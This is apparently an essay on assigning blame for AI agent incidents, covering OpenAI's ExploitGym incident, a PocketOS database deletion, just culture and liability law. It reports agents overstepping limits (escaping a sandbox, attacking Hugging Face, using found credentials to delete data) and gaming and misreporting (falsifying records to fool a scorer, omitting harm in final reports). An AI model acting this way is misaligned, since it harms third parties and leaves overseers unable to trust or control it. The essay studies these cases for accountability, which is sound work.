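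The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. The investigators later worked out that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own estimate was roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to choose more transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300. To test how complete this larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and found the probable author of 99 in the transcripts.

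They learned only on that last visit that agents had falsified some of the records. An investigation that had ended on schedule would have missed this, so it matters a good deal who chooses the evidence and whether outsiders can ask for more.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. It sometimes missed data, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Its errors may also overlap with the errors it was supposed to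 find, as with two reviewers that run on the same model.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free credits and could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They were right to disclose this influence, but it suggests that an investigator who depends on an invitation isn't fully independent.

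### Falsified records and written confessions

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries about what an agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer and seldom considered human readers. More skilful falsification would have been harder to find, so the true share may be higher than 7%.

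OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the outside investigators. Perhaps the graders and monitors used a different record, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

An investigator can guard against falsified logs by comparing records that different parties keep. Wijk and colleagues matched messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI connected its own investigation with Hugging Face's because its agents' files contained two login credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. At PocketOS, Railway's record of the deletion command would serve the same purpose, since the agent had no obvious way to alter it.

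The agents' written reasoning may have been more candid than the record of their actions. They worked hard to alter that record, but the investigators found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning, in which they openly discussed cheating. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors such reasoning much more closely. But Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. Sol classified 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer. This is evidence of what the agents wrote, which may not be why they joined, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

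The PocketOS agent's "confession" is weaker evidence still, because the agent wrote it after the deletion. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model composes a plausible answer from the text in its context, with no separate memory of how it made the choice. Its answer is another reading of the log, like those of the judges in the earlier section, and an angry or leading question can influence it. The agent may list the rules it broke correctly but be wrong about why it broke them.

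Reasoning written before an action becomes part of the model's input for the next step, so it can affect what the agent does. An investigator can test for this effect by editing the reasoning and rerunning the agent, which wouldn't work for a confession because it was written after the action and couldn't have caused it.

Investigators can also infer an agent's motive from its behaviour, without relying on its word. Almost all the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved, which supports the view that agents went there because their tasks were impossible. For a stronger test, investigators could give the main research model the same tasks without the impossible ones and check whether it still looked for help. This would have been the most useful experiment, but they could not run the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, which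 was a reasonable precaution.

### From 26 May to 29 July

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think that investigators should start somewhere else. They summarise a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which treats the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards for which a company can answer. In their view, calling the agents "rogue" helps to build OpenAI's defence. They begin with what its staff knew and decided over 64 days, and most of their evidence comes from OpenAI's own account:

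| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Did not shut the work down |
| 27 June | An alert led to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store as a message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the store | Took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
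| 19–20 July | Agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems and probably Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym |
| 23–29 July | Related models were still running | Shut them down, the last on 29 July |

The decision to resume on 7 July looks worst. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. In Leveson's terms, OpenAI treated a control problem as a failure problem. It fixed the store but left in place the impossible tasks and the thousands of persistent agents looking for a way around them. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, who argues that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test when it should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained new capabilities.

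OpenAI writes that, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But the staff who handled the alert on 27 June knew about it. As at Moerdijk, people in the company had the information, but it did not reach those who needed it. This makes the leaders' decision easier to understand, but it hardly excuses the company, which was responsible for making sure they knew.

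Nguyen and colleagues overstate one part of their case. Their entry for 27 June includes the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, which Wijk and colleagues date to 8–13 July. A reader would think that the on-call staff had seen all of this by 27 June and let it continue. This is an example of the hindsight Leveson warns about, judging people by what happened later.

They also go too far when they say that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions. Even if that is true, a manager can't work out from it which decision to change. We know from studying what the agents did that impossible tasks pushed them towards the board. However, Nguyen and colleagues have the better starting point for judging OpenAI's conduct, because we can learn little from the agents' motives about whether staff responded properly to three warnings.

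### What to blame when hundreds of copies act together

Blaming individual instances is of little use, because if one had been absent, another copy would quite likely have taken its place. If any one of the 700 attackers could have done the damage alone, each would have a degree of responsibility and a Shapley value of 1/700. The real attack was less uniform, since one agent found working credentials and another was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. But other agents soon reproduced their methods, and a smaller message board already existed when an agent set up the main one.

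The copies are more useful as evidence about the model. The single deletion in the previous section could have been bad luck or something the model was likely to do. Here, hundreds of agents faced much the same choice, and more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, which rules out bad luck. But their choices weren't independent, because the agents were reading one another's messages. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that had never found the board might have behaved quite differently.

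The research model supplied 95% of the agents involved, but that figure alone is not a good reason to blame it far more than GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare how likely each model was to join, investigators would also need to know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched and how long they ran.

The design of the test affected how the agents behaved. OpenAI found that letting agents reason for longer made them more likely to use the board. In a later experiment, it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reporting that the version its customers use is safer. If the result holds up, the same model can be dangerous in one setting and much less so in another, so blaming the model alone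 is an incomplete explanation.

Separating the model from the test is useful for planning repairs, because different teams would have to change them. The distinction matters much less for culpability here than it did at PocketOS, where each part belonged to a different company. OpenAI trained the models, chose the test, built the environment and received the warnings. The AI Incident Database lists it as developer, deployer and one of the parties harmed. An investigator who divided the blame among the model, the test, the software store and the monitoring could make each share look small, although OpenAI was answerable for all four.

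Some causal contribution remains for others. Hugging Face's software had flaws, some of its users had left credentials exposed, and the software store, which another company makes, had vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. But only OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave beforehand and could have stopped them, so the developer is the most sensible unit of blame here. (California has since sued it, as a later section explains.)

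Even "OpenAI" covers people in different positions. The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue had seen the message board, but they may have lacked the authority to act on it, or the time or background to recognise what it meant. The leaders who allowed testing to resume had the authority, but by OpenAI's account they did not know about the board.

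## Just culture and the human operator

The OpenAI staff who handled the alert on 27 June advised that the test could continue. That now looks like a bad mistake, but if OpenAI had punished them for it, the next engineer to see something odd might have kept quiet. Just culture is a practice meant to avoid this by protecting people who make or report honest mistakes, while still punishing recklessness and intentional harm.

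The psychologist James Reason set out the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He thought that people would report mistakes only if they trusted their organisation, and that trust needed both protection for most errors and a clear limit to it. To find the limit he drew a culpability tree, a series of questions about one person's unsafe act. Slightly simplified, they are:

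1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm?
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or unauthorised drugs?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure, and was that procedure available, workable and correct?
4. Would a comparable person in the same situation probably have acted in the same way?
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

A "yes" to the first question means sabotage. Culpability generally falls as a case moves down the list. If a person's peers would have done the same, and the person has no such history, the error is blameless.

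The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation human factors. To apply it to the OpenAI staff, a reviewer could show the alert to engineers from another team, with only the information available on 27 June, and ask what they would do.

Few reviewers can set aside their knowledge of how an incident ended. *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure* (Braun, 2026) describes how this hindsight leads investigators to arrange events into a tidier story than anyone lived through, notice every point at which somebody could have acted differently, and treat information that existed somewhere as information people had in front of them.

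David Marx, an engineer who helped to bring just culture into American health care, sorts conduct by the choice behind it, regardless of how much harm followed. A human error is an unintended slip, such as reading the wrong line of a chart, and he recommends consoling the person who made it. At-risk behaviour is a choice whose risk the person does not recognise or wrongly thinks justified, such as skipping a check that has never found anything. He recommends coaching the person and removing whatever rewards the shortcut. Marx reserves punishment for recklessness, which is a conscious decision to ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

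European aviation law makes a similar distinction. EU Regulation 376/2014 defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line operators or others for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that definitions like these still require somebody to decide whether a particular act was "gross" or "reckless". He thinks who draws that line matters more than where it is. A manager who set the staffing level and an operator who worked under it may well see the same shortcut differently. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive and PocketOS's founder each blamed other parties. The chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI", and the founder called the incident a failure by Cursor and Railway.

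### Blameless postmortems and separate investigations

Software companies have a related practice called the blameless postmortem. After an outage, the engineers involved write down what they saw, expected and did, and reviewers assume that they acted sensibly given what they knew. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the practice in his 2012 article *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. The title pairs the two ideas, which helps explain why people confuse them.

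A postmortem leaves out culpability, whereas a just-culture review includes it and sometimes finds that a person was culpable. Braun recommends asking what is responsible instead of who, which is closer to a postmortem, although she also describes just culture as a balance between punishment and blamelessness. A company can use both, with a postmortem after every incident and a separate procedure for the rare case that looks reckless.

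Neither works as well across several companies. An employer can promise its own engineers that they will not lose their jobs for being candid, but nobody could have promised Crane, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic that being candid would not get them sued. Crane had contacted lawyers by the day after the deletion.

Aviation gives the work of preventing accidents and the work of deciding liability to different bodies. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the UN aviation agency ICAO maintains, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts may still assign blame or liability in separate proceedings. The annex also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, and American law bars the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from civil suits for damages.

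Investigations are kept separate from court proceedings partly because witnesses who fear prosecution have good reason to say little. Investigators and courts also need different levels of proof. An investigator can recommend a cheap repair because a fault might have contributed, but a court should not convict anyone on that basis. The outsiders who examined OpenAI's agents had no comparable legal protection or powers, and they needed an invitation to do the work.

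### Does protection from punishment work?

Protecting people who report incidents probably increases reporting. In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity for incidents they reported. Naviair, the national air traffic control provider, received about 15 reports the year before and more than 900 the year after. The rise is too large to be chance, but the new system also made reporting compulsory, so the immunity may explain only part of it.

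The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety. In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors. Those teams had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about errors. A hospital that judged just culture by its incident count could conclude that just culture was doing harm when staff were only reporting more.

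There is less evidence that just culture makes anyone safer. Kaur, Dekker and colleagues (2019) studied Mersey Care, an English health trust, before and after it adopted a version of just culture that focuses on repairing harm. Reports of adverse events rose, suspensions and dismissals fell, and the researchers estimated a saving of about £2.5 million, or 1% of costs. However, the study had no comparison trust, and Dekker was assessing an approach he had long promoted. In a 2018 survey of American hospitals, Marc Edwards found that just culture was widespread but saw no clear link between adopting it and better results. Some hospitals may have adopted the name without changing how managers respond to errors, in which case the survey is weak evidence about the practice itself.

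I would not read these results as a case for going back to punishment, since nobody has shown that punishment works better.

### The moral crumple zone

Just culture assumes that the person under review had some control over what happened, but people who supervise automated systems may have very little. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Blaming the human protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

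A death in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car. The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to limit false alarms. Uber had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was driving.

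| Party | What the NTSB found | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | She failed to watch the road because her phone distracted her (the probable cause) | Negligent homicide charge in 2020, guilty plea to endangerment in 2023, three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too little protection against complacency, all due to an inadequate safety culture (contributing) | A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal liability |
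| Arizona's transport department | Insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing (contributing) | None |

The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a contributing factor.

Elish's idea only partly fits this case. Vasquez had more than nominal control, since her job was to watch the road and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But people who monitor a machine that seldom fails tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked its recordings of them. A comparable operator might well have looked away too, though perhaps not at a phone for so much of the trip. There was a real case against Vasquez, but she was the only party charged with a crime, and she could not have corrected any of the failings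 the NTSB found at Uber.

Jurors and readers of the news may divide blame in a similar way. Awad and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less. But Liu and Du (2022) found the opposite bias, with people blaming the automation and its makers more for a crash that the human and the automation had both caused. The crashes in these studies were imaginary, and the results appear to depend on how researchers describe the crashes.

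### Answering for the machine at work

Experiments with imaginary crashes reveal little about what happens to employees. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, and all had used an AI system at work for at least three months.

The AI assisted the doctors, who made the final decision. In the management cases, the AI's schedule or recommendation became the default, and workers had to justify departing from it. In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and the staff had to explain the result. One banker said of the customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer could only apologise when one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan and the other did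 not. Two branch managers had seen the system refuse loans without taking into account that a bankruptcy was caused by medical bills or a natural disaster, and they had little opportunity to add that information.

Lee and colleagues call this an accountability–authority asymmetry, meaning that a worker remains answerable for a decision after the authority to make it has moved to the AI. The term is useful, but the evidence for it is narrower than summaries of the study suggest. Only the five finance workers regularly had to defend decisions that an AI had made. Each role also came from one industry, so some of the difference between roles may come from differences between banks and hospitals. The workers described awkward conversations with customers rather than punishment, so this is at most an early stage of a moral crumple zone.

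SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a larger study with similar findings. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and found that employers expected workers to defend decisions that an AI had made. When workers learned nothing new from discussing those decisions, having to explain them often pushed the workers into agreeing with the AI.

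Companies may create more of these positions in the name of accountability. SmarterArticles also describes a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group that advises companies to name an accountable human for every decision and to govern the whole system instead of the agent. Naming a person is much easier than giving that person the power to stop the system. Such an appointment meets Reason's standard only if the named person can see what the agent is doing, has time to intervene and can refuse to let it run.

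According to the software company Docker, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that had an engineer's full credentials deleted a production service before the engineer could step in, and a cost-reporting tool was down for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error, not AI". Docker has a commercial interest because it sells tools, and Amazon may be right that somebody set the permissions wrongly. But if the error was in the permissions, the next question is who decided that an agent should inherit all of an engineer's access.

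### Would another developer have stored the token?

At PocketOS, the nearest human was Crane, who also owned the company. The AI Incident Database lists him and PocketOS as deployers of the system, and also lists PocketOS among those it harmed. It lists Railway's software but not Railway itself.

The substitution test must be applied to a specific act, and Crane's company did at least three things that a reviewer might question. The first was creating a token with such broad permissions. A comparable developer would probably have done the same because, as Abdelwahab conceded, this was the easiest kind of token to create. A careful customer could have read the documentation, but few people test every operation a new token permits before using it to change a domain name.

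The second was to leave the token in a file. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, a column for programmers, scorns this, and Crane himself writes that "we would never have stored it" had he known what it could do. Still, the practice is common. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted nearly 24 million new ones in public code on GitHub in 2024, though this doesn't measure what share of developers leave credentials in files. Public code is also a far worse place for a token than a file on a developer's own computer.

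The third was to let an agent work where it could read the file and run commands. The Daily WTF calls it foolish to use Cursor without strict supervision, because its dangers were well known, and assumes PocketOS had turned off the approval prompts. Crane's post is unclear on whether it had. Expecting vendors to reply that he should have used a better model, he writes that he chose the most capable and expensive one available and gave it explicit safety rules. A comparable developer could reasonably have believed this was the careful choice.

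His reliance on backups stored in the same volume as the data is harder to excuse. Railway warned about this in one plain sentence of its documentation, another customer had noticed the danger, and PocketOS's only other usable copy was three months old. Many small companies neglect their backups, but a developer whose customers could not operate without the software had more reason than most to check.

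Crane's conduct looks like what Marx calls at-risk behaviour. He took risks he did not recognise, and nothing in the record suggests that he saw the danger and ignored it. Coaching would be the right response, though he has presumably already learned from the deletion what coaching would teach him.

The result does expose a weakness in the test. Because the test compares people with their peers, it excuses any bad habit that is common enough. No developer would fail for leaving tokens in files if they all did it. The verdict also depends on the choice of peers, since a security engineer would fail where the founder of a small company passes. But a pass still helps an investigator decide where to look next, because correcting one person will not prevent the next incident if most people would have made the same mistake. Railway was in a better position to change what all developers did.

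### Would another model have deleted the volume?

An investigator can apply the same test to the agent by restoring the situation it was in, substituting other models and counting how many delete the volume, in reruns like those described earlier. Nobody outside the companies involved can do this for PocketOS, because Crane's post leaves out the steps before the command.

The closest match is an experiment in Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026). Dhuri gave coding agents a task with an expired or wrong token, left a more powerful token in a file the task did not need, and included documentation for a destructive command. Three agents each did 15 runs with their permission prompts off. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex never used the powerful token or tried the destructive command. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, successfully used the token it found in nine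 runs and tried the destructive command in four. In one of those four, it sent an administrator's token from a backup file, much as the PocketOS agent had done, and a filter blocked the request. Of the 45 runs, 28 ended with the agent asking for confirmation before doing anything destructive.

On this evidence, the PocketOS agent fails the substitution test, because most comparable agents would have stopped or asked. The evidence is thin, though, because fifteen runs without a deletion are consistent with a true deletion rate as high as 18%. Claude Opus 5.5 is also newer than the model at PocketOS. A fair comparison would use models that Crane could have chosen in April 2026, just as a reviewer should compare a doctor with others trained at the time.

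In Dhuri's results, a token that OpenCode had found reached the service in all five runs without project rules, in four of five with a neutral file, and in none of five when the rules prohibited agents from using credentials they had not been given for the task. PocketOS's published rule was about git commands. A rule about credentials might have been more useful, though Dhuri notes that five runs are too few to prove anything.

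The answer is different for other incidents. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, four agents received the same request to tidy up a project, and three destroyed an old settings file.

A model that deleted the file in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) would pass the test, so an investigator would do better to examine the request or the tools.

Wang and colleagues, who have the broadest data, tested five models on 108 rebuilt incidents. All five caused harm in 18 incidents, none did in 51, and only some did in the other 39. Differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained only 2%. Models can still differ widely on a particular task. When Kaya and colleagues gave six small models the same database work, protected data was permanently lost in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model. An average across many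 incidents therefore cannot replace a test of the incident in question.

Swapping the model may also test the wrong part, because the coding tool can matter more. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, combined four coding tools with five models and ran each pair 500 times on harmless requests. Agents overstepped their permission in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs, and the rate ranged from 4.8% for the best pair to 57.2% for the worst. The researchers steered runs towards situations that had already caused trouble, so the overall rate is higher than ordinary users should expect. The coding tool accounted for 56% of the variation between pairs, the model for 21%, and the combination of the two for the rest. For PocketOS, an investigator would need to try Claude Opus 4.6 in other coding tools as well as other models in Cursor.

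The result also depends on the starting point. If the swap happens after the agent has found the token, the new model starts from a search it might never have made. If it happens at the credential mismatch, the new model can act differently, and usually will. In *The Replay Gap* (2026), about three quarters of runs with an early swap departed from the original at the next action, compared with 35% and 6% in the two sets of matched controls. An investigator should therefore let the new model act in a live copy of the system and report results from both starting points. The earlier one tests whether other models would have looked for a token, and the later one tests whether they would have used it.

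A model that fails the test has shown a tendency that comparable models lack. Criticism then shifts to the developer who released it, and also to the operator who chose it if the tendency was public. Anthropic had published the tendency in this case, but Crane would have had to find it in a long technical document about a model sold as the best available.

### What carries over from people to agents

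Just culture's attention to working conditions applies well to AI agents too. Wang and colleagues took the rebuilt incidents that each model repeated most often, where it caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs, and changed one thing at a time. When they restated the rule in the user's message, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs. Adding a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm rate to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. Removing pressure from the task reduced it to 16% for one of the GPT models. Safety researchers have long complained that managers respond to human error with more rules and reminders, which do not seem to work much better on agents than on people.

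Marx's categories apply less well to AI agents. Wang and colleagues also restarted 208 harmful runs just before the harmful step, with small edits. In 53 of them, a warning at either of two points at least halved the harm, which suggests that the agent had not seen the hazard. In 42, the agent kept taking the step even when a warning came immediately before it. That would look like recklessness in a person, but recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk, and these experiments can't show whether the agent did so because they measure only its behavior.

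Investigators need honest reports from agents as much as from people, and often fail to get them. In the same study, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Kaya and colleagues found no usable account in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, mostly because the agent had used up its allotted turns before it could report. A promise of immunity would not have helped with that. Reserving a final turn for the report might, and so would a record that the agent cannot edit. (Whether developers should also protect honest reports during training is a question for a later section.)

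Just culture protects people who report mainly because fear might otherwise keep them quiet, and there is no good evidence that fear keeps an agent quiet. Deterrence also fails, because a sanction deters only someone who expects and remembers it, and the agent at PocketOS would not remember a reprimand the next time it ran. A developer can retrain a model to change its behaviour, but that is a repair rather than a sanction, and it makes sense whether or not the model did anything wrong.

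Desert, the idea that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer for what they did, raises a philosophical dispute. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that people confuse two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers mean that a system runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition mean that a being can govern itself by moral principles it has reflected on. They argue that no current AI system is autonomous in the second sense, and that calling a deletion "autonomous" therefore only hides the role of the people who set the permissions, trained the model and approved its use.

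Others are less sure about the moral status of AI systems. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some systems might realistically become conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. Even if an agent could suffer, that would not make it culpable, just as it does not make an infant or a dog culpable, but it would be a reason not to punish the agent carelessly.

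Deterrence still works on the people who use agents, which is a reason not to excuse operators altogether. In 2025 experiments by Köbis and colleagues, nearly everyone who reported die rolls for money themselves was honest. When participants could instead give a machine a vague goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, most let it cheat. Operators have less reason to write careful instructions if they know that nobody will ask about them.

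## How the law divides responsibility

A lawsuit makes somebody ask about those instructions, and can make a careless operator pay. Suppose one of the car rental firms sued over its lost weekend in a US court. Against each company, it would have to prove that the company's conduct was a factual cause of the loss, that this kind of loss was foreseeable, and that the company breached a duty of care or supplied a defective product. Only then would the court divide the bill. (Lawyers often take these steps in a different order, starting with whether there was a duty at all.)

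Courts usually use the but-for test to decide factual cause, but they make an exception for redundant causes. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, counts each of several acts as a cause if each would have been enough without the others. In the small model, neither the operator nor the toolmaker could deny being a cause by pointing to the other's token. A claimant in a civil case only has to show that causation is more likely than not. The changed prompt in the earlier example would easily meet that standard, because it was necessary for at least 80% of the deletions.

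Foreseeability limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have anticipated. The exact sequence of events need not be predictable. Nobody expected a login problem in a test environment to leave people without rental cars, but an agent with broad access had already deleted a production database at Replit nine months earlier. Non-determinism is a poor excuse, because if an agent deletes data in one run out of 20, a deletion is foreseeable even though nobody can tell which run it will happen in.

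A company breaches its duty of care, and so is negligent, if it omits a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If moving a token somewhere safe costs $50 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 loss by a tenth of a percentage point, the move is worth $100, so the operator should make it.

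A claim for a defective product depends on the product's design, manufacture or warnings more than on whether the maker was careless. The missing delay in Railway's interface might be a design defect, and the lack of any notice about what the token could do might be a failure to warn. However, American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

The rental firms would also have trouble recovering their losses, because American courts seldom award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, with nobody hurt and no property damaged. The law is unsettled on whether deleted data counts as property. The firms would probably have to rely on their contracts with PocketOS, and PocketOS on its contracts with Railway and Cursor. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability in such contracts.

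### When one of the firms cannot pay

Under comparative fault, the court assigns each party a percentage of the fault, including the claimant if it was also careless. The rule on joint and several liability determines who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay. If liability is joint and several, each defendant owes the claimant the whole amount, and one that pays it has to recover the others' shares from them. If liability is several, each defendant owes only its own percentage.

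Suppose three firms cause $100,000 of damage to a blameless customer. Firm A is 60% at fault, firm B 30% and firm C 10%, and firm A is insolvent.

| Rule | Firm B pays | Firm C pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, after B and C settle up | $75,000 | $25,000 | $0 |

Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $100,000 from firm C, which then has to recover $75,000 from firm B. That is B's own $30,000 plus three quarters of the $60,000 that A cannot pay, since B was three times as much at fault as C. If B is insolvent too, C bears the whole $100,000 despite having only a tenth of the fault. This is hard on C, but several liability would leave the customer, who did nothing wrong, to bear the insolvent firms' shares.

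The choice is less clear if the claimant was also careless, as a company in Crane's position might be. If the claimant takes C's place, with 10% of the fault, ordinary joint and several liability would leave B owing $90,000. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law for American states, would instead spread A's missing share over everyone at fault, including the claimant, so B would owe $75,000.

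California applies joint and several liability to financial losses but only several liability to harms such as pain and distress. The harm from a deleted database is mostly financial, so plaintiffs have reason to sue a rich company with a small share of the fault, because it can be made to pay for the whole financial loss. In a chain of AI suppliers, that company will often be the model's developer or the cloud provider.

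Shapley values could provide the percentages of fault, but American juries normally estimate them without a formula. A court would still have to decide who is liable for the agent's share.

### What AB 316 rules out

A court may decide that a defendant is no longer liable if an independent person does something unforeseeable between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A company might argue that its AI agent was such a person. California has barred this argument since January 2026 under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm, but may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

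The argument had little success even before the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which the argument had worked. It cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

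The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation or someone else's fault. The final version expressly protects such evidence, which the version before the committee did not. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make anyone's case easier to prove. Its description seems better than that of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill and calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*.

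If a California court heard a claim over the PocketOS deletion, AB 316 would stop PocketOS, Cursor's maker and Anthropic from arguing that the agent acted on its own. It might not stop Railway, whose chief executive blamed a rogue agent. The ban covers only those who developed, modified or used the agent, and Railway arguably did none of these because it only received the agent's command.

The remaining arguments would still be open to all four companies. Anthropic could say it had no way of knowing about a powerful token in an unrelated file. Cursor's maker could blame the operator that left it there, and PocketOS could blame Railway's process for creating tokens. The law also gives no test for distinguishing the forbidden defence that "the agent acted on its own" from the similar and possibly permitted one that "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this". Developers will probably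 rephrase the first as the second, and evidence such as Anthropic's system card will then matter more than AB 316.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has made some of these claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that a company puts on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. As before, a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if it was not negligent. Software now expressly counts as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, but the directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

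A claimant must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.

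A further presumption is meant for technically complex cases. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions hold:

- Despite any disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, especially because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The claimant shows that the point is at least likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. An AI developer might do so by rerunning the agent many times and showing that it makes the alleged mistake no more often with the supposed defect than without it. This puts the cost of the reruns on the company that has the model, which is sensible because few claimants could run the tests. Disclosure helps less when the evidence is spread across several companies, as it was after the PocketOS deletion, because the directive requires only the parties to the case to disclose evidence.

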